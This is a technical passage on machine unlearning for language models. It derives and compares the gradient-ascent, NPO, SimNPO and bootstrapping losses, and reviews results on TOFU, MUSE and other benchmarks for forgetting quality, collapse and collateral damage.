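Negative preference optimization (NPO) is Zhang and colleagues' remedy. It starts from the DPO loss, divided by $\beta$, which changes only the scale:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta M_\theta)\right]$$

The margin $M_\theta$ has one term for the preferred response $y^+$ and one for the dispreferred response $y^-$. A forget set supplies answers to push down but no preferred alternatives. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each forget-set answer as $y^-$, delete the term in $y^+$, and double the result. Let $r$ be the answer's probability relative to the reference model, which here is the model before unlearning:

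$$r=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The NPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\right]=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+r^\beta\right)\right]$$

Since $r^\beta$ is positive, the loss cannot fall below zero, and it approaches zero as the answer's probability vanishes.

To find the gradient, write $u=\log r$, so that $r^\beta=e^{\beta u}$. The derivative of $\log(1+e^{\beta u})$ with respect to $u$ is $\beta e^{\beta u}/(1+e^{\beta u})$, and its factor $\beta$ cancels the one in $2/\beta$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of $u$ is just the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. This gives

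$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

NPO is therefore gradient ascent with a weight on each answer. Unlearning starts at the reference model, where $r=1$ and the weight is 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight drops to about 0.54 when the answer's log-probability has fallen by 10, and to about 0.013 when it has fallen by 50. Because the log-ratio sums over all tokens, small changes per token can reduce the weight substantially in a long answer. For example, a fall of 10 spread evenly over 50 tokens makes each token only 18% less probable but reduces the weight by almost half.

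The constant $\beta$ controls how much NPO differs from gradient ascent. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $r^\beta$ goes to 1 for any fixed $r$, so every weight goes to 1 and the NPO gradient becomes the gradient-ascent gradient. The losses also agree in the limit, up to terms that don't depend on the model being trained:

$$\lim_{\beta\to0}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}-\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2\right]=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right]$$

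Deleting the preferred response also leaves NPO with the squeezing effect. In DPO, the upward push on $y^+$ can cancel the softmax terms that favour likely tokens, but NPO has no such push. NPO's weight makes the effect weaker as an answer becomes less likely, but doesn't change its direction.

### How much more slowly NPO diverges

A simple calculation shows how much the weight slows the fall. Suppose that an undamped step always lowers an answer's log-probability by 1. Under NPO, each step lowers it by the current weight instead. With $\beta=0.1$, the total changes in log-probability are roughly as follows:

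| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | −29 |
| 1,000 | −1,000 | −53 |
| 10,000 | −10,000 | −76 |

Under gradient ascent, ten times as many steps produce ten times the fall. Under NPO, they add only about 23 units, which is $\log(10)/\beta$.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. Training uses gradient descent with step size $\eta$ on $n_f$ forget examples. The theorem assumes that there are no more examples than input dimensions, that the inputs are linearly independent, and that their lengths and the length of the initial parameter vector stay within fixed bounds. It also requires the inputs to be nearly perpendicular, with inner products of at most a constant divided by $n_f$. Let $D(t)$ be the total change in the logits on the forget set after $t$ steps, measured as the length of the vector of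 changes. For gradient ascent,

$$D(t)\ \text{is of order}\ \frac{\eta\,t}{\sqrt{n_f}}$$

For NPO with a step size of at most 1, two different constants $c$ give an upper and a lower bound of the form

$$D(t)\ \text{is of order}\ \sqrt{n_f}\,\log\left(1+\frac{c\,\eta\,t}{n_f}\right)$$

A logarithm grows exponentially more slowly than a straight line, which is the basis for the claim that NPO approaches collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. NPO still diverges, and the theorem does not limit how far.

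The theorem also measures movement only on the forget examples, while collapse affects the model's other behavior. Nearly perpendicular inputs interfere little with one another, and a linear model cannot change its internal representations as a neural network does. So the proof explains why the push weakens, but the evidence that a weaker push reduces collapse comes from experiments.

One of those experiments used a small classifier in which a fixed random layer fed a trainable one. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 1,200 examples, then unlearned 200 of them over 2,000 steps. Both gradient ascent and NPO came close to the retrained model on the forget set within 1,200 steps. Gradient ascent then kept moving away from the retrained model on the other 1,000 examples, even when the loss also included those examples. When NPO's loss included them, its distance from the retrained model grew slowly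 and levelled off. In the setting where forgotten and retained inputs had different averages, gradient ascent diverged despite a learning rate ten times smaller than NPO's.

### Which weights depend on the answer's own probability

NPO was not the first loss with a fading push. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop language models from repeating themselves. In their tests, 43% of the word sequences they checked in a model's most-likely-token output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability $p$ of an unwanted token by minimizing $-\log(1-p)$, alongside the usual loss on the correct token. The gradient of this loss is

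$$\nabla_\theta\left[-\log(1-p)\right]=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta\log p$$

The weight on the gradient-ascent term is thus $p/(1-p)$, which is very large when the token is almost certain and falls to zero as the token's probability does. Gradient ascent pushes on the token's own logit with strength $1-p$, so the weighted push has strength $p$ and shrinks as the model assigns the token less probability.

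The weight also changes what happens to bystander tokens, which are neither correct nor unwanted. The likelihood term lowers each bystander's logit and the unlikelihood term raises it. Welleck and colleagues find that, when the two terms have equal coefficients, the logit rises overall only if the unwanted token has a probability above 0.5. When the unwanted token is rare, the unlikelihood term therefore raises other tokens' logits only slightly, whereas gradient ascent still boosts the likely ones.

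Wang and colleagues' weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's log-probability by $p^\alpha$. If training treats this factor as a constant when computing gradients, the factor is the damping weight. Their experiments used an $\alpha$ of 5 or 7, so the damping is severe. With $\alpha=5$, a token at probability 0.5 has a weight of 0.03. They compare the method to early stopping because it stops lowering each token's probability at a different time.

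SimNPO, by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, removes the reference model from NPO and divides the log-probability by the response's length $|y|$. Its usual form is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)\right]$$

Without division by length, the weight on most long answers would be close to zero from the start, because a long answer has a tiny total probability even when the model has memorized it.

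The table compares the weights for a one-token answer that had a probability of 0.9 before unlearning, using $\alpha=5$, and $\beta=1$ for both NPO and SimNPO. In the formulas for unlikelihood training and weighted gradient ascent, $p$ is the probability of a single token, while in the SimNPO formula it is the probability of the whole response.

| Loss | Weight on $\nabla_\theta\log p$ | At 0.9 | At 0.5 | At 0.1 | At 0.01 |
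|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Unlikelihood training | $\dfrac{p}{1-p}$ | 9 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.010 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | $p^\alpha$ | 0.59 | 0.031 | 0.00001 | $10^{-10}$ |
| NPO | $\dfrac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| SimNPO | $\dfrac{1}{\lvert y\rvert}\cdot\dfrac{2p^{\beta/\lvert y\rvert}}{1+p^{\beta/\lvert y\rvert}}$ | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.020 |

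Every loss in the table except gradient ascent pushes less as the unwanted answer becomes less probable. DPO does not do this reliably, because its weight $\sigma(-\beta M_\theta)$ depends on the margin between two responses. If the preferred and dispreferred log-probabilities have both fallen by 50, the margin is still zero, so DPO pushes the dispreferred response down with the same weight as at the start of training. With $\beta=0.1$, NPO's weight on that response would have dropped to 1.3% of its starting value. Conversely, if the preferred log-probability rises by 50 and the dispreferred one doesn't change, DPO's weight falls to 1.3% of its starting value even though the dispreferred response is as likely as before.

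DPO's weight therefore gives the least protection when both probabilities fall together, which is the usual form of likelihood displacement. A weight that depended on the dispreferred response's own probability would keep shrinking then. This difference comes from the form of the loss, so it exists even when DPO and NPO push down the same text from the same starting model.

NPO and SimNPO differ in what they compare the answer's probability with. Under NPO, $r=1$ for every answer at the start, so even an answer that had a probability of 0.01 before unlearning starts with a weight of 1. With $\beta=1$ and one token, SimNPO gives that answer a weight of 0.02. Fan and colleagues call NPO's behaviour reference model bias. They argue that NPO gives too much weight to answers that were already unlikely, and that it acts like plain gradient ascent early in training, when all its weights are near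 1. In their measurements, most NPO weights were still close to 1 in the first pass through the data, and general performance dropped more in the early passes under NPO than under SimNPO.

A controlled test supports part of this argument. Fan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on sequences of states from Markov chains, which are random processes, with known transition probabilities. They then trained it to forget two groups of chains while trying to preserve a third. When one forget group had sequences of 5 steps and the other had 20, NPO damaged the retained chains more than SimNPO did by the time it had forgotten the short sequences as well as a retrained model. Markov chains are far simpler than language, but the test shows that the choice of weight can matter when answers differ in length.

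### Forgetting fictitious authors

Testing unlearning on real text is difficult because a fact may occur in many places in the training data and a retrained model rarely exists. The benchmark *TOFU* (2024), short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids both problems by using invented people. GPT-4 wrote 20 biographical question-and-answer pairs for each of 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 4,000 pairs, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people). These forget sets contain 40, 200 and 400 questions (*Distribution Preference Optimization*, 2025). To get the retrained model, researchers fine-tune another copy of the original model on only the remaining authors.

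The main measure of forgetting starts from the truth ratio. For each question $q$, GPT-4 wrote one paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the correct answer and five wrong answers $\hat a_i$ in the same style. The truth ratio compares their probabilities, adjusted for length:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\pi_\theta(\hat a_i\mid q)^{1/|\hat a_i|}}{\pi_\theta(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two whole distributions, then checks whether the truth ratios on the forget set differ between the unlearned and the retrained model. Forget quality is the p-value of this test. Zhang and colleagues count a value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, though it means only that the test did not detect a difference between the models. To check the measure, *TOFU* compared models fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors. The p-values on the forget data were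 between 0.77 and 0.99, so ordinary differences between retrained models do not produce low scores.

Model utility measures how useful the model remains after unlearning. It is the harmonic mean of nine scores, three on each of three sets of questions, so a single score near zero brings utility near zero. The sets cover the fictitious authors the model should still know, real authors, and facts about the world. The three scores are the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer, the word overlap between the model's output and that answer, and a truth-ratio score.

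Zhang and colleagues ran unlearning on Llama-2-7B-chat for ten passes over the forget set and averaged the results over five runs. When the model had to forget two authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then deteriorated sharply. With 10 or 20 authors, its forget quality never reached 0.05. Stopping early would limit the damage, but the best stopping point varied with no clear pattern. NPO's forget quality rose and then leveled off.

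With 10 authors to forget, only the variants of NPO achieved a forget quality above 0.05. With 20, only NPO plus a loss on the retained authors did so while preserving most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues compared the methods at whichever pass gave each its highest forget quality. Selecting the pass this way requires a retrained model, which developers wouldn't normally have, but it helped the gradient-ascent variants as well as NPO.

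The outputs also differed. After gradient ascent, the model tended to repeat words or write nonsense. After NPO with the retain loss, it answered questions about forgotten authors fluently but incorrectly, much as a model that never saw them might. Zhang and colleagues also tried DPO with variants of "I don't know" as the preferred response and the original answer as the dispreferred one. This restores the term that NPO deletes, so the loss directs some of the probability toward the preferred response. But part of the effect spread to prompts unrelated to the forget set, and the model claimed ignorance on common-knowledge questions too.

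Larger forget sets were harder to unlearn. NPO with a retain loss was the only method with a forget quality above 0.05 when forgetting 20% and 30% of the authors. At 50%, with equal weights on its two loss terms, its forget quality fell to about 0.001. Zhang and colleagues then raised the weight on the retain loss to 5 for forgetting 50% and to 12 for forgetting 90%. With these weights, forget quality exceeded 0.05 and utility exceeded 0.55 in both cases. No other method they tried came close to these results, though they tuned the weights only for NPO. For every forget set above 10%, they computed the truth ratio only on the standard 10% subset, so forget quality doesn't directly measure forgetting for the remaining authors in the set.

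Fan and colleagues repeated the test with 10 authors and the same base model:

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | $1.9\times10^{-9}$ | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | $3.6\times10^{-9}$ | 0.56 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | 0.99 | 0.58 |

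The average truth ratio after gradient ascent was 0.66, the same as the retrained model's, but the test rejected the match because the two sets of ratios were distributed differently. NPO's forget quality was 0.81 on the half of the forget set with longer answers, but only 0.58 on the half with shorter answers and close to zero on answers the model had memorized strongly.

### Where NPO stands on later benchmarks

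Other comparisons from 2024 showed that NPO reduces damage without eliminating it. In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024), NPO had the best forget quality among the existing methods on TOFU but reduced the model's utility by 17% on average. Fan and colleagues also used MUSE, a benchmark with real news articles and books. On knowledge the model should keep, NPO lowered the score from 54 to 38 for news and from 67 to 24 for books. SimNPO scored 40 and 48, and gradient ascent scored zero on both. On the news data, NPO nearly eliminated word-for-word recall of the forget set, but the model's score on questions about the same articles fell only from 63 to 57, compared with 33 for the retrained model. A text's low probability is therefore poor evidence that the model has lost its content.

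In Wang and colleagues' experiments, stronger damping did not necessarily weaken removal. They tested Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on all three TOFU forget sets, with a penalty that kept the models' predictions on retained data close to the original ones. Despite this penalty, plain gradient ascent left both models with zero utility on the 5% and 10% sets. Weighted gradient ascent kept higher utility than NPO in all six comparisons, and less of the forgotten text could be recovered by prompting the model with the text's opening words.

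The results on forget quality were mixed. Weighted gradient ascent beat NPO in four comparisons but did worse with Llama-2-7B on the 5% and 10% sets. NPO's forget quality on the 5% set was also far below 0.05, whereas Fan and colleagues report 0.79. The two studies used different penalties, training lengths and tuning procedures, and Wang and colleagues aimed for complete removal. A method tuned for that aim can easily go beyond what a retrained model would show.

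In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tried to make such comparisons fairer. They gave eight methods 27 tuning trials each on TOFU and combined ten measures into scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. The privacy score is based on attacks that try to detect whether a text was in the training data. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores.

| Method | Utility | Privacy | Forgetting | Overall |
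|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.79 | 0.003 | 0.97 | 0.009 |

SimNPO ranked first, and NPO tied with two other methods at a much lower score. NPO's utility was almost perfect, so its low overall score does not indicate collapse. Its forgetting score was well above the retrained model's, which means it made the answers too unfamiliar. An attacker can detect unlearning from unusually low probabilities as well as unusually high ones. Gradient ascent had the same problem to a greater degree, with a forgetting score of 0.97.

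This pattern fits the losses. NPO's damping weight slows the fall in the answer's probability, but the loss keeps decreasing until that probability reaches zero, far below its level in a retrained model. SimNPO's loss has the same theoretical minimum, so its better score reflects the path it took during a limited amount of training. Dorna and colleagues also had to tune the methods without the privacy measures, which require a retrained model, so the settings they chose could allow too much forgetting. They report that other ranking schemes produced very different orders, so SimNPO's lead over NPO depends partly on the scoring.

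Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures themselves. They trained 30 models with the forget-set knowledge and 30 without it, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The raw probability of the answer scored 0.82 and the truth ratio 0.95. But when they retrained unlearned models on the forget set, the truth ratio often recovered faster than in a model never trained on the material. A model may therefore have high forget quality even though the knowledge is easy to restore.

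Researchers still used TOFU and forget quality in October 2026. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) studies a model that receives successive deletion requests, and selects settings by the harmonic mean of forget quality and utility after the last request. This excludes settings that badly damage the model as well as those that barely forget. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* argues that even when gradient ascent or NPO succeeds on standard measures, it may have redistributed probability without removing the underlying knowledge.

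### What a retain loss adds

Most of the better results above depend on a retain loss, which is the SFT loss on the retain set. Training minimizes the forget loss plus a multiple of the retain loss. When the forget loss is gradient ascent, this is called gradient difference. Like the preferred term in DPO, the retain loss raises the probability of selected answers, but it does so on different prompts from the forget loss. It helps by opposing changes to the shared parameters that would damage the retained answers. It doesn't specify what the model should say in place of a forgotten answer.

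Wang and colleagues measured those changes with the G-effect, the inner product between the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss on some other data. Apart from its sign, this is the inner product that governs gradient entanglement, but taken between the forget set and other text instead of between two responses to one prompt. Under gradient ascent on 5% of TOFU, the effect on the forget set reached about $-3.5\times10^5$, and the harm to other data followed a similar path at a similar scale. Both were much smaller under NPO. All the forget losses they examined still harmed other data, and small amounts of harm accumulated over many steps, so they recommended a retain term even with damping.

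A retain loss cannot completely fix gradient ascent. The gradient-ascent loss has no lower bound, so the sum of the two losses has none either. Making the forget-set answers improbable enough can therefore outweigh any finite increase in the retain loss. The NPO loss and the retain loss are both at least zero, so their sum is bounded below. In *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), models trained with gradient difference lost much of their utility on TOFU, and replacing gradient ascent with a different forget loss largely prevented this.

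The weight of the retain loss also affects how well the model forgets. Zhang and colleagues varied it from 0 to 5 while using NPO to forget 10% of the authors. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose up to a weight of about 2 and then fell. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the style and structure of answers while NPO removes particular facts, and that the combination resembles a retrained model. At higher weights the forget term may become too weak. They also tracked how far the model's predictions on the forget set moved from the original model's. This distance grew extremely large under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO, so maximizing it would be a poor way to unlearn.

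### Why collapse is broader than displacement

Likelihood displacement concerns particular responses. A model that shows it may still write well, rank answers correctly and give good alternatives. Catastrophic collapse is a loss of general usefulness, even on prompts unrelated to the forget set. A collapsed model gives almost no probability to its former answers, so it would meet the likelihood part of the definition of displacement for nearly any response.

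The causes overlap only partly. In both gradient ascent and DPO, a negative gradient affects other outputs because the parameters are shared. But gradient ascent also has an unbounded loss, and the weight on the gradient of the answer's log-probability stays at 1 however unlikely the answer becomes. DPO's loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. The collapse seen with gradient ascent is therefore weak evidence that DPO will severely damage a model, and better evidence of what a negative term can do when nothing in the loss limits it.

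Fan and colleagues' results for NPO include a case between the two. On the fictitious authors the model was meant to remember, the length-adjusted probability of the correct answer fell from 0.99 to 0.51, even though the retain loss pushed it up. The overlap between the model's output and the correct answer also fell, from 0.98 to 0.47, so this was more than a harmless change of wording. The overlap hardly changed on real authors (0.93 to 0.91) or world facts (0.91 to 0.90). By the retain-set measure, NPO caused displacement without collapse, and the displacement harmed closely related knowledge. Gradient ascent reduced both the probability and the overlap on the retained authors to 0.00, along with the overlap on real authors and world facts.

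## Which answers gain and lose probability after unlearning

Unlearning moves probability from the forgotten answer to other answers to the same prompt, and it can also lower the probability of answers to other prompts. The answers that gain probability show whether the model still reveals the forgotten fact, and the losses on other prompts show how much unlearning has damaged the model's other knowledge.

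### Paraphrases that keep the forgotten fact

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the outputs of Llama 3.2 1B after gradient ascent and after NPO on TOFU's 10% forget set. The models chose the most likely next token at each step. After gradient ascent, the model repeated the word "always" when asked about the professions of an invented author's parents.

The model remained fluent after NPO. Before unlearning, it answered that the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, it answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability score of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, and the new answer's overlap with the original wording was only 0.20. Both measures suggest successful forgetting, but the model still gave the fact it was meant to forget, which Li and colleagues call spurious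 unlearning.

If the two probability scores use TOFU's length adjustment, they are averages per token, and the probability of the whole answer falls by a far larger factor. A 20-token answer has a total probability of about 0.67 when the average is 0.98, and about $4\times10^{-25}$ when the average is 0.06. About two thirds of the model's probability for that prompt would then have moved to other answers.

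This one example is weak evidence, because English is an easy guess and a model never trained on the author might give the same answer. For a broader comparison, Li and colleagues collected answers from the original model using beam search, which keeps several of the most likely partial answers at each step. They sorted these by probability into a top 20%, a middle 40% and a bottom 40%, and had another language model rate how close each answer's meaning was to the forgotten one. The top band was closest. The NPO model's outputs fell between the top and middle bands, and were considerably closer to the forgotten answers than a retrained model's outputs were, which guessing alone can't explain.

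Li and colleagues also tracked each band's log-probability during training. The top band rose at first under both methods while the forgotten answers fell. It later collapsed under gradient ascent but stayed high under NPO. Without the initial rise, a paraphrase's survival could mean only that training never affected it. The rise also fits the squeezing effect, in which lowering one answer's probability favours answers that are already likely. Beam search finds only fairly likely answers, though, so even the bottom band is far more probable than most possible text.

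Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, found a related pattern when they blended the parameters of original and unlearned models in different proportions. As the unlearned model's share increased, word-for-word recall declined first and deeper forgetting came later. A small update may therefore stop a model from reproducing the exact wording of a fact it still knows.

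### One peak or several

In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe a "probability seesaw", in which lowering one token's probability raises the probability of others. They examined the five most likely next tokens in models trained on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of synthetic private information. In their account, where the probability goes depends on the original distribution. If it has several peaks, as in their Llama-2 example, suppressing the top token first makes the second most likely token more probable, and that token may also be sensitive. Further training suppresses the second token too and spreads probability over random tokens. If the distribution has only one peak, as in their Gemma example, the probability goes directly to random tokens.

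The squeezing effect predicts the runner-up's gain in probability. The direct move to random tokens seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' results. A forgotten answer with an average probability of 0.98 per token has a single high peak at most positions, yet NPO produced a paraphrase instead of random tokens.

The softmax calculation suggests a way to reconcile them. Suppose the forgotten token has a probability of 0.98 and twenty others have 0.001 each. Lowering the forgotten token's probability raises the others equally, so the result is nearly uniform. Now suppose one alternative has 0.01 and ten others have 0.001 each. The distribution still has one obvious peak, but once that peak is gone, the leading alternative holds at least half of the probability. The result therefore depends on how the remaining probability is distributed, which a count of peaks may not show.

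Within a single softmax, pushing down one token's probability always raises that of the most likely remaining token. If that token later falls too, the cause must be updates from other positions or prompts, which affect it through shared parameters. In Li and colleagues' gradient-ascent runs, likely alternatives rose in probability before they collapsed.

The two accounts agree on the early rise and later breakdown under gradient ascent, but they differ on the outcome of NPO. The retention term may explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues' NPO model scored only 1.1 out of 5 for fluency on the forget questions when trained with a loss on retained answers. It scored 4.7 when trained with a penalty for changing its predictions on the retain set, but an automatic check showed that it had failed to forget 18% of the answers. Li and colleagues tracked individual runs, so their results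 are better evidence for the order of events than those of Xu and colleagues, who inferred it by comparing differently trained models.

### Suppressing the likely alternatives as well

Li and colleagues propose two remedies, which they call bootstrapping because the model's own predictions become new targets for unlearning. The token version, BS-T, works at each position of a forgotten answer:

1. Take the model's $k$ most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. Call the result $q$.
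2. Mix $q$ with the forgotten token, giving weight $\lambda$ to $q$ and $1-\lambda$ to the forgotten token. Call the mixture $t$.
3. Lower the log-probability of every token in proportion to its share of $t$, treating $t$ as a constant when computing gradients.

With free logits, a step of size $\eta$ changes the logit of token $v$ by $\eta(p_v-t_v)$. If $v$ is one of the $k$ likely tokens but not the forgotten one, this equals

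$$\Delta z_v=\eta\,p_v\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{P_k}\right)$$

where $P_k$ is the total probability of the $k$ tokens. Gradient ascent raises the same logit by $\eta p_v$. BS-T therefore weakens the upward push on likely alternatives, but reverses it only if $\lambda$ is greater than $P_k$.

In the earlier example, answers A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and A is the one to be forgotten. With $k=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a step of size 1 raises the logit of B by 0.10, compared with 0.25 under gradient ascent. B then receives 65% of the probability that A loses, instead of 77%.

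The sequence version, BS-S, suppresses whole alternative answers. For each forget-set question, the model generates several high-confidence answers, which are added to the forget set. Training then minimizes a weighted sum of the unlearning loss on the original answers and the same loss on the generated ones. That loss can be gradient ascent, BS-T or another method's loss. Developers can generate the answers once before training or replace them periodically as the model changes.

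In Li and colleagues' runs, both versions steadily lowered the log-probability of the forgotten answers and the top band. The table shows their overall TOFU scores when trained with a retain loss. The overall score is the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score, and higher is better.

| Model | Authors forgotten | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
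| Llama 3.2 1B | 5% | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

BS-S beat NPO in every comparison, though by only 0.01 for the larger model at 10%. BS-T did worse than NPO only for Llama 3.2 3B at 5% (0.55 against 0.57). The forgetting score includes the probability of a paraphrase but doesn't directly measure whether the model's own output contains the fact. To check outputs, Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated the bootstrapped models' answers as more natural and less similar to the forgotten ones than the baselines' answers.

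The difference was clearer on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge where random guessing scores 0.25. BS-S reduced accuracy to 0.26 on biology and 0.27 on cybersecurity, compared with 0.27 and 0.30 for NPO. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, BS-S scored 0.54 and NPO scored 0.44, down from 0.58 for the original model. Suppressing more answers therefore did not reduce general knowledge more in this test.

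### Why damage concentrates near the forget set

Unlearning also harms answers it was not meant to change. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, measured this harm for each example by comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one. They found that the harm was concentrated in examples close to the forget set, and called this localized collateral forgetting.

As in the linear classifier described earlier, gradient ascent on one example changes the prediction for another only to the extent that the two share features. In linear regression, let $x_f$ be the features of the forgotten example and $x_q$ those of a retained one. After $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on the forgotten example's squared error, the prediction for $x_q$ has changed by

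$$\frac{\langle x_q,x_f\rangle}{\|x_f\|^2}\left[(1+2\eta\|x_f\|^2)^T-1\right]e_f$$

where $e_f$ is the model's initial error on the forgotten example. With $\|x_f\|=1$, $\eta=0.05$ and 20 steps, the bracket is about 5.7. A retained example with an overlap of 0.8 then moves by 4.6 times the initial error, and one with an overlap of 0.1 moves by 0.57 times that error. For random data with noisy labels, Dolgova and Stich prove that the expected extra squared error relative to retraining grows with the square of the overlap, apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. By that rule, the first example suffers 64 times as much damage as the second.

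In a neural network, the internal representation takes the place of these features. Two pictures of couches activate many of the same internal features, and the last layer applies the same weights to both. Changing the weights to misclassify one picture therefore also affects the other.

Dolgova and Stich tested this on image classifiers. They deleted half of the couch pictures from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and applied gradient ascent. Overall test accuracy barely reflected the damage, at 69.6% compared with 72.1% for the retrained model. On the couch pictures that the model was supposed to keep, accuracy was 66.6%, compared with 99.7% for the retrained model.

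Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, derive a formula for the gap between the outputs of an unlearned and a retrained model. It covers gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with a retain loss. In linear regression with a single forgotten example, the gap on any other example $a$ is

$$\text{gap}_a=\frac{\rho}{n}\cdot\frac{k_{af}\,e}{1-\frac{\rho}{n}k_{ff}},\qquad k_{af}=x_a^\top H_r^{-1}x_f$$

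Here $\rho$ is the weight of the forget term, $n$ is the number of training examples, and $e$ is the retrained model's error on the forgotten example. $H_r$ describes how strongly the retain data and the training penalty on large parameters constrain each direction in parameter space. Its inverse downweights features that many retained examples constrain and amplifies those that few constrain. Unlearning one example may therefore do little damage to another that shares its features, if other retained data determine the predictions for those features.

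The term $k_{ff}$, the forgotten example's overlap with itself under the same weighting, determines how much the gap is amplified. The denominator doubles the gap when $\frac{\rho}{n}k_{ff}$ is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when it is 0.9. At 1, the objective no longer has a unique minimum. NPO's weights can shrink the forgotten example's contribution, but they don't remove the overlap through which that contribution affects other examples.

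The formula is exact for gradient difference in linear regression. For neural networks it is an approximation that holds near the retrained model. Zhao and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers, where the correlation between predicted and actual gaps on retained examples was 0.72 to 0.97 for gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO. It did not work for gradient ascent without a retain loss, because the unlearned model ended too far from the retrained one.

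Evidence for language models is weaker. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Zhao and colleagues used approximate overlap scores, computed before unlearning, to predict which retained examples would change most. The rank correlations were 0.26 to 0.49, well above chance but no better than those of simpler measures such as each example's loss. The scores did not predict the size of the gap. In Fan and colleagues' TOFU results, NPO damaged answers about retained fictitious authors but hardly affected those about real ones, which also fits the idea of local damage.

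The mechanism is closely related to gradient entanglement. In a linear model, the gradient of a prediction is the feature vector, so $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ is an inner product of gradients, like $\langle g^+,g^-\rangle$ in DPO. But every DPO step also pushes the preferred response up, while unlearning pushes up an answer outside the forget set only if it is in the retain set. Dolgova and Stich prove that, in a logistic regression that unlearns by training on random labels, fine-tuning on all retained examples can restore the predictions for those examples but leave errors on nearby new ones, which checking only the retain set would miss.

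### Unlearning without a negative term

If the negative gradient causes the damage, methods without one should avoid it. *Model Collapse Is Not a Bug but a Feature in Machine Unlearning* (Scholten, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) trains models only on their own filtered answers. For each forget-set question, the model generates several answers. The method gives each answer a higher reward the less its wording overlaps with the model's original answer, then samples one at random, weighted by reward. SFT raises the selected answer's probability, while a retain loss protects other knowledge. The next round samples from the updated model.

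Suppose the original answer has a probability of 0.9, the model generates five answers, and the filter picks a different answer whenever there is one. The original is then selected only if all five samples match it, which has a probability of $0.9^5\approx0.59$. If training reproduces the selected answers perfectly, the original's probability is 0.59 after one round, 0.07 after two and about two in a million after three. The original loses probability only because probabilities must sum to one and training raises the selected answers. A training step that raises one answer's probability also lowers the logits of the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the most likely alternatives fall furthest, which is the opposite of squeezing.

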